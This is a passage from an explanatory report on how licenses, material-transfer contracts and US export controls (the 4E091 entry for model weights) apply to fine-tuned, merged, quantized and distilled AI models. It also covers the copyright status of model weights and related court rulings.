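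The agreement relies on limiting who receives the material, which must stay in one scientist's laboratory. Anyone else who wants it has to ask the provider. NIH warned that an organization outside the agreement may not be bound by it, so each provider needs assurance that the recipient has signed, which a public model hub can't offer.

*The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), administered by AUTM, the association of university technology managers, ends once the material becomes generally available from third parties, for example through a catalog. The recipient is then bound to the provider only by the least restrictive terms on which others offer it. This closing clause is sensible for a cell line that anyone can order, but it would be risky in a model license. A single upload of model A under a permissive label might loosen the terms for everyone who had accepted the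 original ones, unless the clause counted only authorized copies.

### A contract that each recipient passes on

Plant breeders need to share samples beyond a closed group. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which has 155 parties, pools samples of major crops for breeders around the world. Each transfer uses the same contract, the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006) of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Recipients can accept it by signing, by using a sample packaged with the terms, or by clicking a box online.

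A recipient may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, and may not claim rights that limit others' access to it in the form received. Anyone who passes a sample on must use a new copy of the same agreement and notify the treaty's governing body. After that, they have no further responsibility for what the next recipient does, which gives them an incentive to comply. A breeder who passes on an unfinished variety must also list the treaty material it derives from.

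A company must pay when it sells a variety that incorporates treaty material and prevents others from using that variety for further research and breeding. The rate is 1.1% of sales after a 30% deduction, or 0.77% of total sales. Unlike the EU's rule on chemicals in products, the contract sets no minimum share, so any genetic part of the original counts. A pedigree can serve as evidence that a variety incorporates the material.

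The contract also makes FAO a "third party beneficiary", which can start dispute proceedings and demand information and samples from either party to any transfer. FAO can therefore act against someone several transfers away from the original supplier, but not against someone who received seed without the contract.

By August 2025, according to FAO's *Report of the Secretary* (2025), providers had recorded 116,763 of these agreements, covering more than seven million samples and about 23,900 recipients in 189 countries. Payments have been disappointing. FAO's *Benefit-sharing Fund* (2025) lists $824,680 from users since the fund began, or 2.2% of its income, and one Dutch seed company paid almost nine-tenths of that. Governments contributed 90% of the fund voluntarily. A clause can therefore reach tens of thousands of recipients without raising much of the money its authors wanted. The low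 total doesn't prove that companies are evading payment, because breeding takes years and companies owe nothing on varieties that remain open to other breeders.

Some seed also leaves the system without the contract. Meienberg and Kloppenburg (2025), in *The Use of the SMTA by the USDA*, report that the US national genebank attaches the contract to seed sent abroad, but not to most seed sent to US addresses. The US government holds that the treaty doesn't cover purely domestic transfers. Because only the destination matters, a foreign company could apparently avoid the terms by having its order delivered within the United States. Meienberg and Kloppenburg, who work for groups that promote open access to seed, estimate that these shipments make up at least 28% of transfers worldwide. The estimate is rough, since it compares one year of US shipments with an 18-year global average and counts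 every domestic shipment as lacking the contract. Even so, a large supplier that leaves off the terms gives every user an easy way to avoid them, and a popular repackager of AI models could do the same by leaving off a model's terms.

An attempt to reform the contract failed in Lima in November 2025, after 12 years of negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) describes three main disputes, over which crops to include, how companies should pay, and whether they should pay for using digital records of a plant's genetic sequence. Most developing countries wanted every user to subscribe and pay a percentage of all its sales of a crop, including varieties that contained no treaty material. The current contract offers this as an option, at 0.5%. A subscription removes the need to trace a variety's ancestry, but some developed countries wanted to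 keep payment by product as well.

On the last evening, the chair proposed adopting a revised contract and settling the rates at the next session. Many developing countries refused. They had received a complex legal text late and only in English, and it did not require payment for sequence data. The delegates merely took note of the proposal, which left the existing contract in place.

### The definitions applied to model weights

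In the earlier example, B and C are fine-tunes of A. Under the NIH definitions, an exact copy of A on another site is progeny. If A can process images and someone publishes just the part that does so, that part is an unmodified derivative. B and C are modifications. Ownership of a modification is easier to divide for weights than for cells, because subtracting A's weights from B's leaves exactly the changes B's maker made.

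Adapters fit these categories less well. An adapter contains none of A's numbers, so its maker could distribute it freely as an "other substance", but a copy of A with the adapter's changes added in is a modification. Whether A's terms applied to the same fine-tuning would therefore depend on how its maker saved it.

Quantization is also ambiguous. Q looks like a modification of M because rounding changes nearly every number, but it looks like progeny because the aim is to preserve M's behavior. This matters because a recipient may give modifications to nonprofits but may not pass on progeny at all. Q is more clearly a modification of A, since it contains A only as part of a modified model.

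M is harder to handle because the agreement was written for one provider and M has two parents. A's developer, B's maker and C's maker would each own part of M. If B's terms required every derivative to use B's license, and C's terms required C's, M's maker could not publish M without breaking one of them, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between them.

The contributions can also be hard to find. Suppose one of A's weights is 1.00, and fine-tuning raised it to 1.10 in B and lowered it to 0.85 in C. In M it is

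0.6 × 1.10 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 1.00,

the same as in A. At that position, M shows no sign of either fine-tune. Changes will rarely cancel so neatly across billions of weights, but someone who has only A and M can see just the combined change, not who made which part.

The plant contract works better for mixed ancestry. All treaty material comes under the same terms, so two parents from the pool can't impose conflicting licenses. The contract also requires breeders to list the treaty material behind an unfinished variety, which would have kept A on M's record. The merging software lists only B and C.

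Neither contract handles distillation well. Suppose a developer trains a new model, D, on text that A generated. D contains no weights from A, so under the NIH agreement it is an "other substance" and its maker owns it outright. A protein made from supplied DNA, however, belongs to the provider as an unmodified derivative. By the same logic, all text A generates would belong to A's developer, which few users would accept. Even then, D would not contain the text, only numbers adjusted to fit it. A's developer could forbid distillation by contract, but the ban would bind only people who accept the contract. The dispute over sequence data in the plant treaty is about much the same gap, since a company with a published gene sequence may be able to use what is valuable in a seed without receiving the seed.

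## Export classification and the US attempt to apply it to model weights

Unlike the contracts for seeds and cell lines, which bind only people who accept them, US export law applies to anyone who handles a listed item. It can still apply after the item is taken abroad or built into other products. In January 2025 the US government extended this system to the weights of the most advanced AI models, but it never enforced the extension and repealed it in November 2026.

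### How an item gets its number

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, regulates exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled items, each with a five-character export control classification number, or ECCN. In 4E091, the number for model weights, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology (as opposed to equipment or software), and the last three digits identify the entry. Each entry describes an item by its technical properties and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether a shipment needs a license. Items that match no entry are labeled EAR99, and most of them need no license.

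Exporters normally classify their own products by comparing the specifications with the list. They can ask the manufacturer for the classification number or request an official classification from the bureau, but an exporter that relies on a manufacturer's wrong number is still responsible for the shipment. Because the number depends on what the product can do, a redesigned product must be checked again.

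The exporter reports the classification number to the government in its electronic export filing and is not generally required to tell the customer. But exporters of certain military and satellite items must print the number on the invoice, and some license exceptions, which allow exports without an individual license, require the exporter to give the recipient the number.

For most listed items, the invoice must also carry a destination control statement. This tells the recipient that the US government controls the goods and has authorized them only for the named country and recipient. It also says that nobody may resell or transfer them elsewhere without US approval or another legal basis, even after building them into something else. The statement is only a warning, and the restriction applies whether or not a later buyer sees it. The statement is required only for physical shipments,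 so a company that sends model weights over the internet doesn't have to include it.

### When US rules follow an item into a foreign product

Two rules determine whether a product made outside the United States comes under US export law. Under the first, the de minimis rule, the product is covered if controlled US content makes up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25% but 10% for a few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. Controlled US content means US parts, software or technology that would need a license if shipped to the same destination separately.

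Suppose a German company sells a measuring machine for $200,000. The machine contains a US controller worth $36,000, which would need a license for the customer's country, and a US pump worth $40,000, which would not. Only the controller counts:

$36,000 / $200,000 = 18%.

The company can ship the machine to this customer without considering US export law, but 18% would be over the limit for Iran. If the company cut its price to $140,000, the share would rise to 25.7%, and the machine would come under US law for the original customer too, even though no part had changed. A machine that comes under US law doesn't always need a license, so the exporter next has to classify the complete machine.

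Calculating the de minimis share of a merged model is as hard as applying the EU's percentage for chemicals to it. The share is also a fraction of the item's price, and most merged models have no price.

The second rule, the foreign direct product rule, can apply to a product with no US parts. It covers specified items that a foreign company makes directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment comes from such technology. A chip made in Taiwan can come under US law because of the machines used to make it. This rule suits AI models better than the first, because a model contains no trace of the chips that trained it, but its developer knows which chips they were.

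### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added limits on chip exports and created a classification entry, 4E091, that covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau used training compute as a stand-in for capability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

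Sending such weights to any country required a license. An exception covered companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Companies based anywhere else could expect a refusal. The bureau was this strict because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak could give a hostile group permanent access to the model. The bureau added no restrictions on using a model through its developer's servers.

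The foreign direct product rule extended the entry to models trained abroad on controlled chips. To apply the rule, the bureau treated a data center as the plant and its chips and servers as the major equipment.

To count operations, a developer added up the original training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting data. The entry explains the arithmetic with a simple one-layer network, in which each training example takes about six operations per weight: two to compute an output and four to work out the corrections. By the same estimate, a language model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens (word fragments), would need

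6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold.

The count also included some distillation, which the seed and cell-line contracts handle badly. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A small model trained largely on private text from a controlled closed model would therefore have been controlled as well.

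There were three exclusions:

- **Published weights.** The entry did not cover them, however much compute the training took. US export rules treat technology as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A model whose license limits redistribution might not qualify.
- **Closed models behind the best open one.** The bureau's introduction describes these as models less powerful than the most powerful open model, but the entry itself uses a number of operations. It asks how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer was exempt, even if its developer's secret methods had made it more capable. The figure could rise as better open models appeared, but improvements in training methods were not supposed to lower it.
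- **Models built on published weights.** These stayed exempt unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the floating figure in the previous exclusion, whichever was higher. The introduction gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the legal text. (The EU has a comparable test for modified models, set at one-third of the original compute.)

### Three models under the rule

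Suppose the floating threshold is 2 × 10^26 operations. Kestrel, a closed US model, is controlled because it was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Plover is a published model trained with 2 × 10^26. Three companies make new models from Kestrel and Plover and keep the weights private.

| New model | Calculation | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of Kestrel, using 10^23 more operations | 3 × 10^26 + 10^23 = 3.001 × 10^26, above the floating figure | Yes |
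| Fine-tune of Plover, using 10^24 more operations | The allowance is 25% of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25, and the fine-tuning is well within it | No |
| 4-bit copy of Kestrel | Rounding adds no training, so the total is still 3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Fine-tuning Kestrel cannot remove its classification, because training only adds to the total operation count. Plover's fine-tune could become controlled, but only with far more training. If the company used 6 × 10^25 operations, it would exceed the allowance and bring the total to 2.6 × 10^26, which is above the floating figure.

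The export rule is clearer about quantized copies than the NIH agreement on biological materials, under which a quantized copy could be either an unmodified descendant or a modification. For models made abroad, a note in the rule expressly includes weights altered by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques. The bureau added that a foreign model would stay under the rule even if the later training were done on uncontrolled chips. The entry for US models has no such note about quantization, but its definitions lead to the same result because quantization doesn't change the amount of training behind the weights.

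The entry doesn't mention merging. For two fine-tunes of Kestrel, the natural method would be to count Kestrel's training once and add both rounds of fine-tuning. The provision on generated data likewise forbids counting any training operation twice. The merged model would be controlled however small Kestrel's share in the average.

### What the next developer would have to know

Diluting a controlled model would therefore not have ended the duty, although dilution can do so for chemicals under the EU's 0.1% threshold. But the rule depended on good records, because the weights don't contain the information needed to classify a derivative. Its maker had to know how much training every earlier version had received, whether any of those versions had been published, and how much of the training data came from other models.

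To classify a fine-tuned model, a customer would have needed the supplier to disclose the original model's training operation count as well as its classification. If the floating threshold were 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.99 × 10^26 would be correctly labeled as uncontrolled. A customer who fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^24 operations, about 1% more, would bring the total to 2.01 × 10^26 and make it controlled.

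The rule did not require anyone to disclose the history behind a model's classification. According to its introduction, exporters using the exception for partner countries had to give the recipient the classification number for covered items, including 4E091. But the heading of the provision limits this duty to chips and their related software and technology. Even on the broader reading, the recipient would have learned only the number.

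The bureau did enlist cloud companies. It warned them that training a controlled model for a customer based outside the partner countries, or owned by a company based outside them, created a substantial risk of illegal export. It expected them to ask whether the customer planned to send the model abroad. Cloud companies are well placed to check because a large data center, like a smelter in a metal supply chain, is a chokepoint, and its operator can estimate the amount of training from its own records instead of relying on the customer's word.

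The lack of a duty to disclose training history might not have mattered much in practice. Few organizations could train a model of this size, and they would usually negotiate any transfer of closed weights with a known recipient, who could insist on seeing that history. Still, a disclosure requirement would have taken developers little effort to meet, and it would have helped when a model was transferred a second or third time.

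Publication caused a more basic problem because it restarted the count of additional training operations. Suppose one company fine-tunes Plover with 4 × 10^25 operations, and a second company then adds 3 × 10^25 and keeps the result private. If the first company gave its model to the second privately, the additional training since Plover totals 7 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the allowance of 5 × 10^25, so the final model is controlled. If the first company published its model, only the second company's 3 × 10^25 operations count, so the same final model is exempt.

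### The argument over published weights

The bureau gave practical reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights let small research groups study safety, small companies build specialized products such as translation apps, and governments examine a model's risks for themselves. The bureau concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the dangers, and the government would keep watching for changes. It also exempted weaker closed models, because people would have little reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download.

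Critics of open release reply that publication cannot be undone. The bureau's case for refusing licenses supports them, since it argued that even one leak would make further spread of the weights difficult to stop. Publishing a model makes that spread certain. Under the rule, a US developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them for anyone in the world to download.

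The critics' argument was fairly weak for the open models of January 2025, which were trained with less compute than the rule's threshold. It is much stronger for the exemption as written, which had no upper limit. A published model trained with 10^27 operations would also have been exempt, and could have raised the floating figure enough to exempt closed models too. Because the publisher could be a foreign company, the United States did not fully control the threshold. The bureau could have amended the rule in response, but only after the weights were public.

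Requiring a license to publish model weights would also have faced legal objections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

The exemption makes the rule almost irrelevant to models on public hubs. If A, the base model in the earlier example, counted as published, its fine-tunes, their merge and the quantized copy could all circulate without anyone having to classify them. The entry would have applied mainly to weights their owners were already trying to keep secret.

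### Withdrawal and the rules that followed

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the department's under secretary for industry and security gave the order not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and its promise of a much simpler replacement.

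Congressional auditors found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and in the Code of Federal Regulations despite the announcement (GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). They also found that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The bureau had sent a final rule to the White House for review that February but withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

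The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the entry for model weights, 4E091, along with most of the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new restrictions cover chips, the data centers that use them and the factories that make them, but do not include a replacement for 4E091. Unpublished weights may still come under broader US rules on dangerous end uses and prohibited recipients, which did not depend on that entry.

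The new chip controls are designed to continue to apply after the chips are sold. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that rents out significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. There is no de minimis allowance, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't exempt them. A data center that later changes its use may also need a license, even if, as Morrison Foerster notes, whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. Such a rule is easier to enforce for chips than for weights, because a data center has an address and an owner and can't copy its chips.

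4E091 shows how a regulatory class can go out of date. If a developer had written "4E091" into a model file in February 2025, the label would have been correct then, unenforced from May 2025, and wrong from November 19, 2026. A record of the training compute, the parent models and the date would still be accurate, and the next holder could use it to classify the model under the law in force at the time.

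## Model licenses that bind later versions

The US export rule exempted published weights, so the main conditions on most models on public hubs are those their developers chose to put in a license. Some developers use short licenses borrowed from open-source software, some add a list of forbidden uses, and a few large companies write their own. These licenses differ in what anyone who modifies and republishes a model must pass on. Most also rest on the assumption that someone owns a copyright in the weights, which may not be true.

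### What the licenses require

The MIT license requires only that every copy include the copyright line and the license text. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on the work to include the license, mark the files they changed and reproduce the credits in the NOTICE file if there is one. They may put their own changes under different terms. Neither license restricts how people use the work, and neither mentions models trained on its outputs.

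The Apache license defines a derivative as a work based on the original whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship". A quantized copy hardly fits that definition, because software made it by rounding the model's weights. But the license also covers any form produced by "mechanical transformation" of the source. That phrase was written for compiled programs, but it describes quantization well. The uploader of a quantized copy therefore has to include the license whether or not the copy counts as a derivative.

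OpenRAIL licenses (Open and Responsible AI Licenses) restrict how a model may be used. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had one, and so did StarCoder, a code-writing model from the BigCode research project. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version must include the same or similar use restrictions in their own legal terms and provide a model card at least as good as the original. The forbidden uses are specific. For example, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes a ban on using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

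The Stable Diffusion license also defines derivatives unusually broadly. Its definition includes any model built to perform similarly by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs, and it names distillation as an example. Under terms like those of the NIH agreement on biological materials, such a model would belong entirely to its maker.

Meta's Llama license has changed with almost every version. Meta (2023) required anyone who distributed Llama 2 or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement and to keep a one-line copyright notice in a text file. It also banned using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Llama 3 added a rule on naming derivative models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a comparison of the two texts, shows that Llama 3.1 dropped the ban on improving other models but extended the naming rule to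 models made with Llama's outputs. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the extended rule.

| | Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include | License, existing credits, a note of changes | License, existing credits, a note of changes; BigCode's version adds a model card | The agreement and a one-line copyright notice |
| Display | Nothing | A notice to users that the restrictions apply | "Built with Llama" on a website, product page or similar |
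| Name | Free choice, but no right to the owner's trademarks | Free choice | Must begin with "Llama" |
| Forbid | Nothing | The listed uses | The uses in a separate policy |
| Meaning of "derivative" | A work with original changes | Any model based on the weights, or on outputs in order to imitate the model | Not defined |
| Models trained on outputs | Not mentioned | Count as derivatives if they imitate the model | Must follow the naming rule |

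The licenses also differ in how they reach later recipients. Under Apache, the original owner grants rights directly to everyone who gets a copy, so a careless distributor doesn't cut off later recipients. OpenRAIL has a full flow-down clause, which requires distributors to pass on its use restrictions. Meta requires distributors to provide a copy of its agreement, which states that anyone who uses the model accepts the terms.

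Meta's naming rule seems to cover a model distilled from Llama but not later models distilled from that one. If a developer trains model D on text from Llama, D's name has to begin with "Llama". But D contains none of Llama's weights, so its maker probably doesn't have to pass on the agreement. Someone who later trains model E on D's text has used D's outputs, not Llama's.

Some terms depend on who the recipient is. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the license for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there, though they may still use products that contain such models. So someone who lives in Lyon and downloads a quantized copy of Llama 4 has no license to it, but a label such as `llama4` doesn't include that restriction.

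### What the uploader of Q owes

In the running example, base model A has a naming rule like Meta's and a ban on medical diagnosis like OpenRAIL's. Assume for now that both are valid, and that A's license also requires each distributor to pass on its text and restrictions. The person who uploads Q, the 4-bit copy of a merge of B and C, then owes four things:

1. A name for Q that begins with A's name, whatever M was called.
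2. The full text of A's license next to the weights, since the GGUF license key holds only a short identifier.
3. Terms for Q that forbid medical diagnosis.
4. Anything B's and C's makers required for their own changes.

The fourth item can make the whole list impossible to satisfy. Suppose B is called A-Law, C is called A-Tax, and each maker requires the name of any derivative to begin with the name of its own model. A name that begins with "A-Law" meets the requirements for A and B, but it can't also begin with "A-Tax", as C's maker requires.

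Copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a derivative to release it under the same license, cause a more common version of this problem. The best-known one, the GNU General Public License (GPL), forbids extra restrictions on later versions, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. If B were under the GPL and C under OpenRAIL, M's maker would have to add use restrictions to satisfy C and leave them out to satisfy B. Two copyleft licenses can also conflict. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats re-releasing a GPL model under another copyleft family, such as the EU's public license, as an unresolved legal problem.

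### Lighter terms for most, new ones for large companies

Several leading developers have moved towards permissive licenses. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a license with OpenRAIL-style restrictions, then switched to MIT for R1 a month later and expressly allowed distillation. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. Google replaced its own restrictive Gemma terms with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in 2026. Derivatives of Gemma 3 are still under the old terms, so a label that just reads `gemma` remains important.

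Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are also under Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that Qwen has a usage policy as well, which its model cards don't mention. If a base model's card omits a restriction, the cards of models derived from it are unlikely to include it.

By contrast, the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were turning open licenses into a way to charge, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free", September 2026). Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5, for example, requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Moonshot still put the weights of its flagship on Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

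Obligations for ordinary users have therefore shrunk since 2024, while a few developers have added obligations for large companies. Terms with a size threshold are hard to keep attached to a model. A hobbyist who quantizes the model has no obligations under the display clause and little reason to mention it, but a large company may download the hobbyist's copy.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

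A copyright license is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Someone who breaks its conditions loses the permission, and further copying becomes infringement. The owner can also sue a stranger who copies the work without seeing the license. Open-source licenses bind people who signed nothing in this way, and a US appeals court upheld the approach in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). A's developer would need a copyright to sue Q's uploader on this basis, as Monsanto needed its patent to sue Bowman.

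Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think developers probably have no copyright in model weights in the United States. US copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, and refuses to register what the machine then makes. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the values of the billions of weights. They also argue that copyright doesn't protect processes or methods of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

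They consider three ways around this:

- **Weights as software.** Courts protect compiled programs even though people can't read them. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.
- **Weights as a compilation of training data.** Developers mostly don't own the data. US law protects a collection only if the selection was creative, and taking everything available on the web is not.
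- **The code that runs the model.** Copyright probably protects it, but users can run the same weights with other software.

A developer without copyright has to rely on contract. Meta's official download page makes people accept the license, but many people get models from copies that don't. Henderson and Lemley note that users regularly re-upload models "with license terms modified or omitted". Anyone who downloads such a copy has no agreement with the original developer.

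Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. US courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court held that copyright law almost never overrides a simple contract between two parties. In 2022, another ruled that the website Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying song lyrics that Genius did not own. A California judge took a similar view in 2024, when X tried to stop a company from collecting its users' public posts.

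Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most vulnerable under this doctrine. Naming rules and limits on copying are also at risk, because they regulate what copyright regulates. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive, since they concern what someone does with a model. In the running example, A's ban on medical diagnosis is therefore more likely to hold up than its naming rule, though only against people who accepted the license.

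When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, no developer had gone to court over responsible-use terms, despite widespread misuse of open image generators. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting its first Llama model without permission, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

### Replies to the argument

The argument from authorship is stronger than the argument from function, because courts protect compiled programs, which are also functional. But authorship is a matter of degree. Someone who writes a thousand training examples by hand and fine-tunes a model on them has more control over the result than someone who trains on the whole web. Copyright might therefore cover B's changes even if it doesn't cover A, which would be odd, since A cost far more to make. Henderson and Lemley claim only that weights are unprotectable "in most cases".

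Legal protection for model weights may also differ in other countries. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, although the government has consulted on ending this. The EU has a separate database right based on investment instead of creativity, but it covers collections whose items people can look up individually, a description that hardly fits a table of weights. Henderson and Lemley cite legal scholars who raise similar doubts about copyright in weights in Canada and the EU.

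A more practical reply is that licenses influence behavior even if no court would enforce them. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) describes OpenRAIL licenses as better suited to setting norms than to binding anyone. The argument is fairly convincing for easy duties such as giving credit, which most people will accept if they know about them. It is much less convincing for use restrictions, because the people they are meant to stop are the least likely to care about norms.

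The uncertainty is a risk for the uploader as well as the developer. If copyright protects A's weights, Q's uploader needs permission and doesn't have it, because M's card contains no license. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that copyright has no defense of good-faith reliance on a supposed license, so believing that the model was free to use would not help. If copyright does not protect the weights, the uploader has no obligation to A's developer.

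### Two rulings on what weights contain

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on.

In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics largely word for word. The court concluded that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that storing them as probabilities made no legal difference. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover this storage. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

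In London, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's pictures, so she rejected this argument. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

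The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics, while the model in the London case did not, on the evidence, store the pictures. A court could follow both rulings by asking in each case what the model has memorized.

Neither court decided whether a developer owns the weights. If a model contains song lyrics, the songwriters own the rights in those lyrics. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might be able to take legal action against anyone who uploads a copy of the model, including someone like Q's uploader, as long as the lyrics survived merging and rounding. The developer who paid for the training might have no such right. Developers are also unlikely to argue that their weights store copyrighted text because, as Henderson and Lemley observe, the people suing them make that argument.

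### The ban on removing license information

Separately, Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes the author's name, the owner's name and the terms for using a work. It also forbids distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed the information. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, even if the owner can't prove a loss.

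*Neo4j v. PureThink* applied the rule to a software license. Neo4j had released a version of its database under a strong copyleft license, the AGPL, with an added clause that prohibited selling the software. The defendants were involved in distributing a version without the added clause. They cited a sentence in the AGPL that lets recipients remove "further restrictions". A federal court in California ruled that the sentence did not allow them to remove a restriction the owner itself had imposed. The court treated the deleted terms and ownership notices as copyright management information, and in 2024 it awarded Neo4j $597,000 in damages.

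One of the defendants, John Mark Suhy, appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the AGPL, filed a brief in 2025 supporting his reading of the license. The dispute is partly about how to read the AGPL, so a reversal on that point would not necessarily mean that license terms fall outside section 1202.

The ruling looks useful for model licenses, but Section 1202 has two limits. The person must have removed the information intentionally, or distributed copies knowing that it was gone. They must also have known, or had good reason to know, that this would help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. In the running example, the merging software never writes a license field, M's maker may not have noticed, and Q's uploader removed nothing. Section 1202 therefore does little about ordinary neglect, though it can punish someone who deletes a license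 on purpose.

Second, there has to be a copyright to infringe. People wrote Neo4j's database software, so its copyright was not in doubt. If nobody owns a copyright in A's weights, deleting A's license from a folder that holds only weights probably violates nothing. A developer would have a stronger claim if the repository also contained code and documentation, which copyright protects.

### Licenses with less to pass on

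If a license imposes fewer obligations, fewer can be lost as the model is modified and shared. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive license designed for models. A single text covers the weights, code, documentation and any data the developer releases. It grants rights under copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so it doesn't depend on which of these turns out to protect weights. Anyone who redistributes the model has to keep the license and the existing notices of origin. The license puts no conditions on outputs.

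If A, B and C were all under OpenMDW, Q's uploader would owe only those two things, and the merge would cause no conflict.

Adoption of the license is still small. OpenMDW (2026) counted 48 groups of model releases under it by the end of August, from 12 groups of publishers. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48, having announced in May that it would use version 1.1 for future releases in four of its model families. Arcee AI, the company behind mergekit, has also adopted the license. The count excludes quantized copies and other repackaging by third parties, so it doesn't show whether the license stays attached when other people modify the models.

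Even a very simple license can be mislabeled. OpenMDW found that the listing for OpenSeek-Small-v1, a Chinese model, had at times named a different license from the one in the repository's license file.

*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes building licenses from standard parts instead of using a single standard text. Its ModelGo licenses work like Creative Commons licenses for photos and writing. A developer picks from options for attribution, noncommercial use, no derivatives, responsible use and share-alike (copyleft), and the license's name lists the choices. MG-BY-NC, for example, requires attribution and forbids commercial use.

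Standard options would help most with merges. If B were under MG-BY-NC and C under MG-BY-RAI (responsible AI), M's maker could tell from the names alone that M involved both a commercial ban and use restrictions. Software could check this too, which it can't easily do with a dozen custom licenses. The weakness is adoption, because developers who want few conditions already have MIT and Apache, and those who want special conditions, such as a display rule for large companies, would not find them among the five options.

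Duan and colleagues also acknowledge the main objections to worrying about model licenses: copyright in models is uncertain, many users never agreed to any terms, and a distilled model is arguably not a derivative. Standard wording resolves none of these objections, but it helps people who already want to comply.

### Copyleft that starts with the training data

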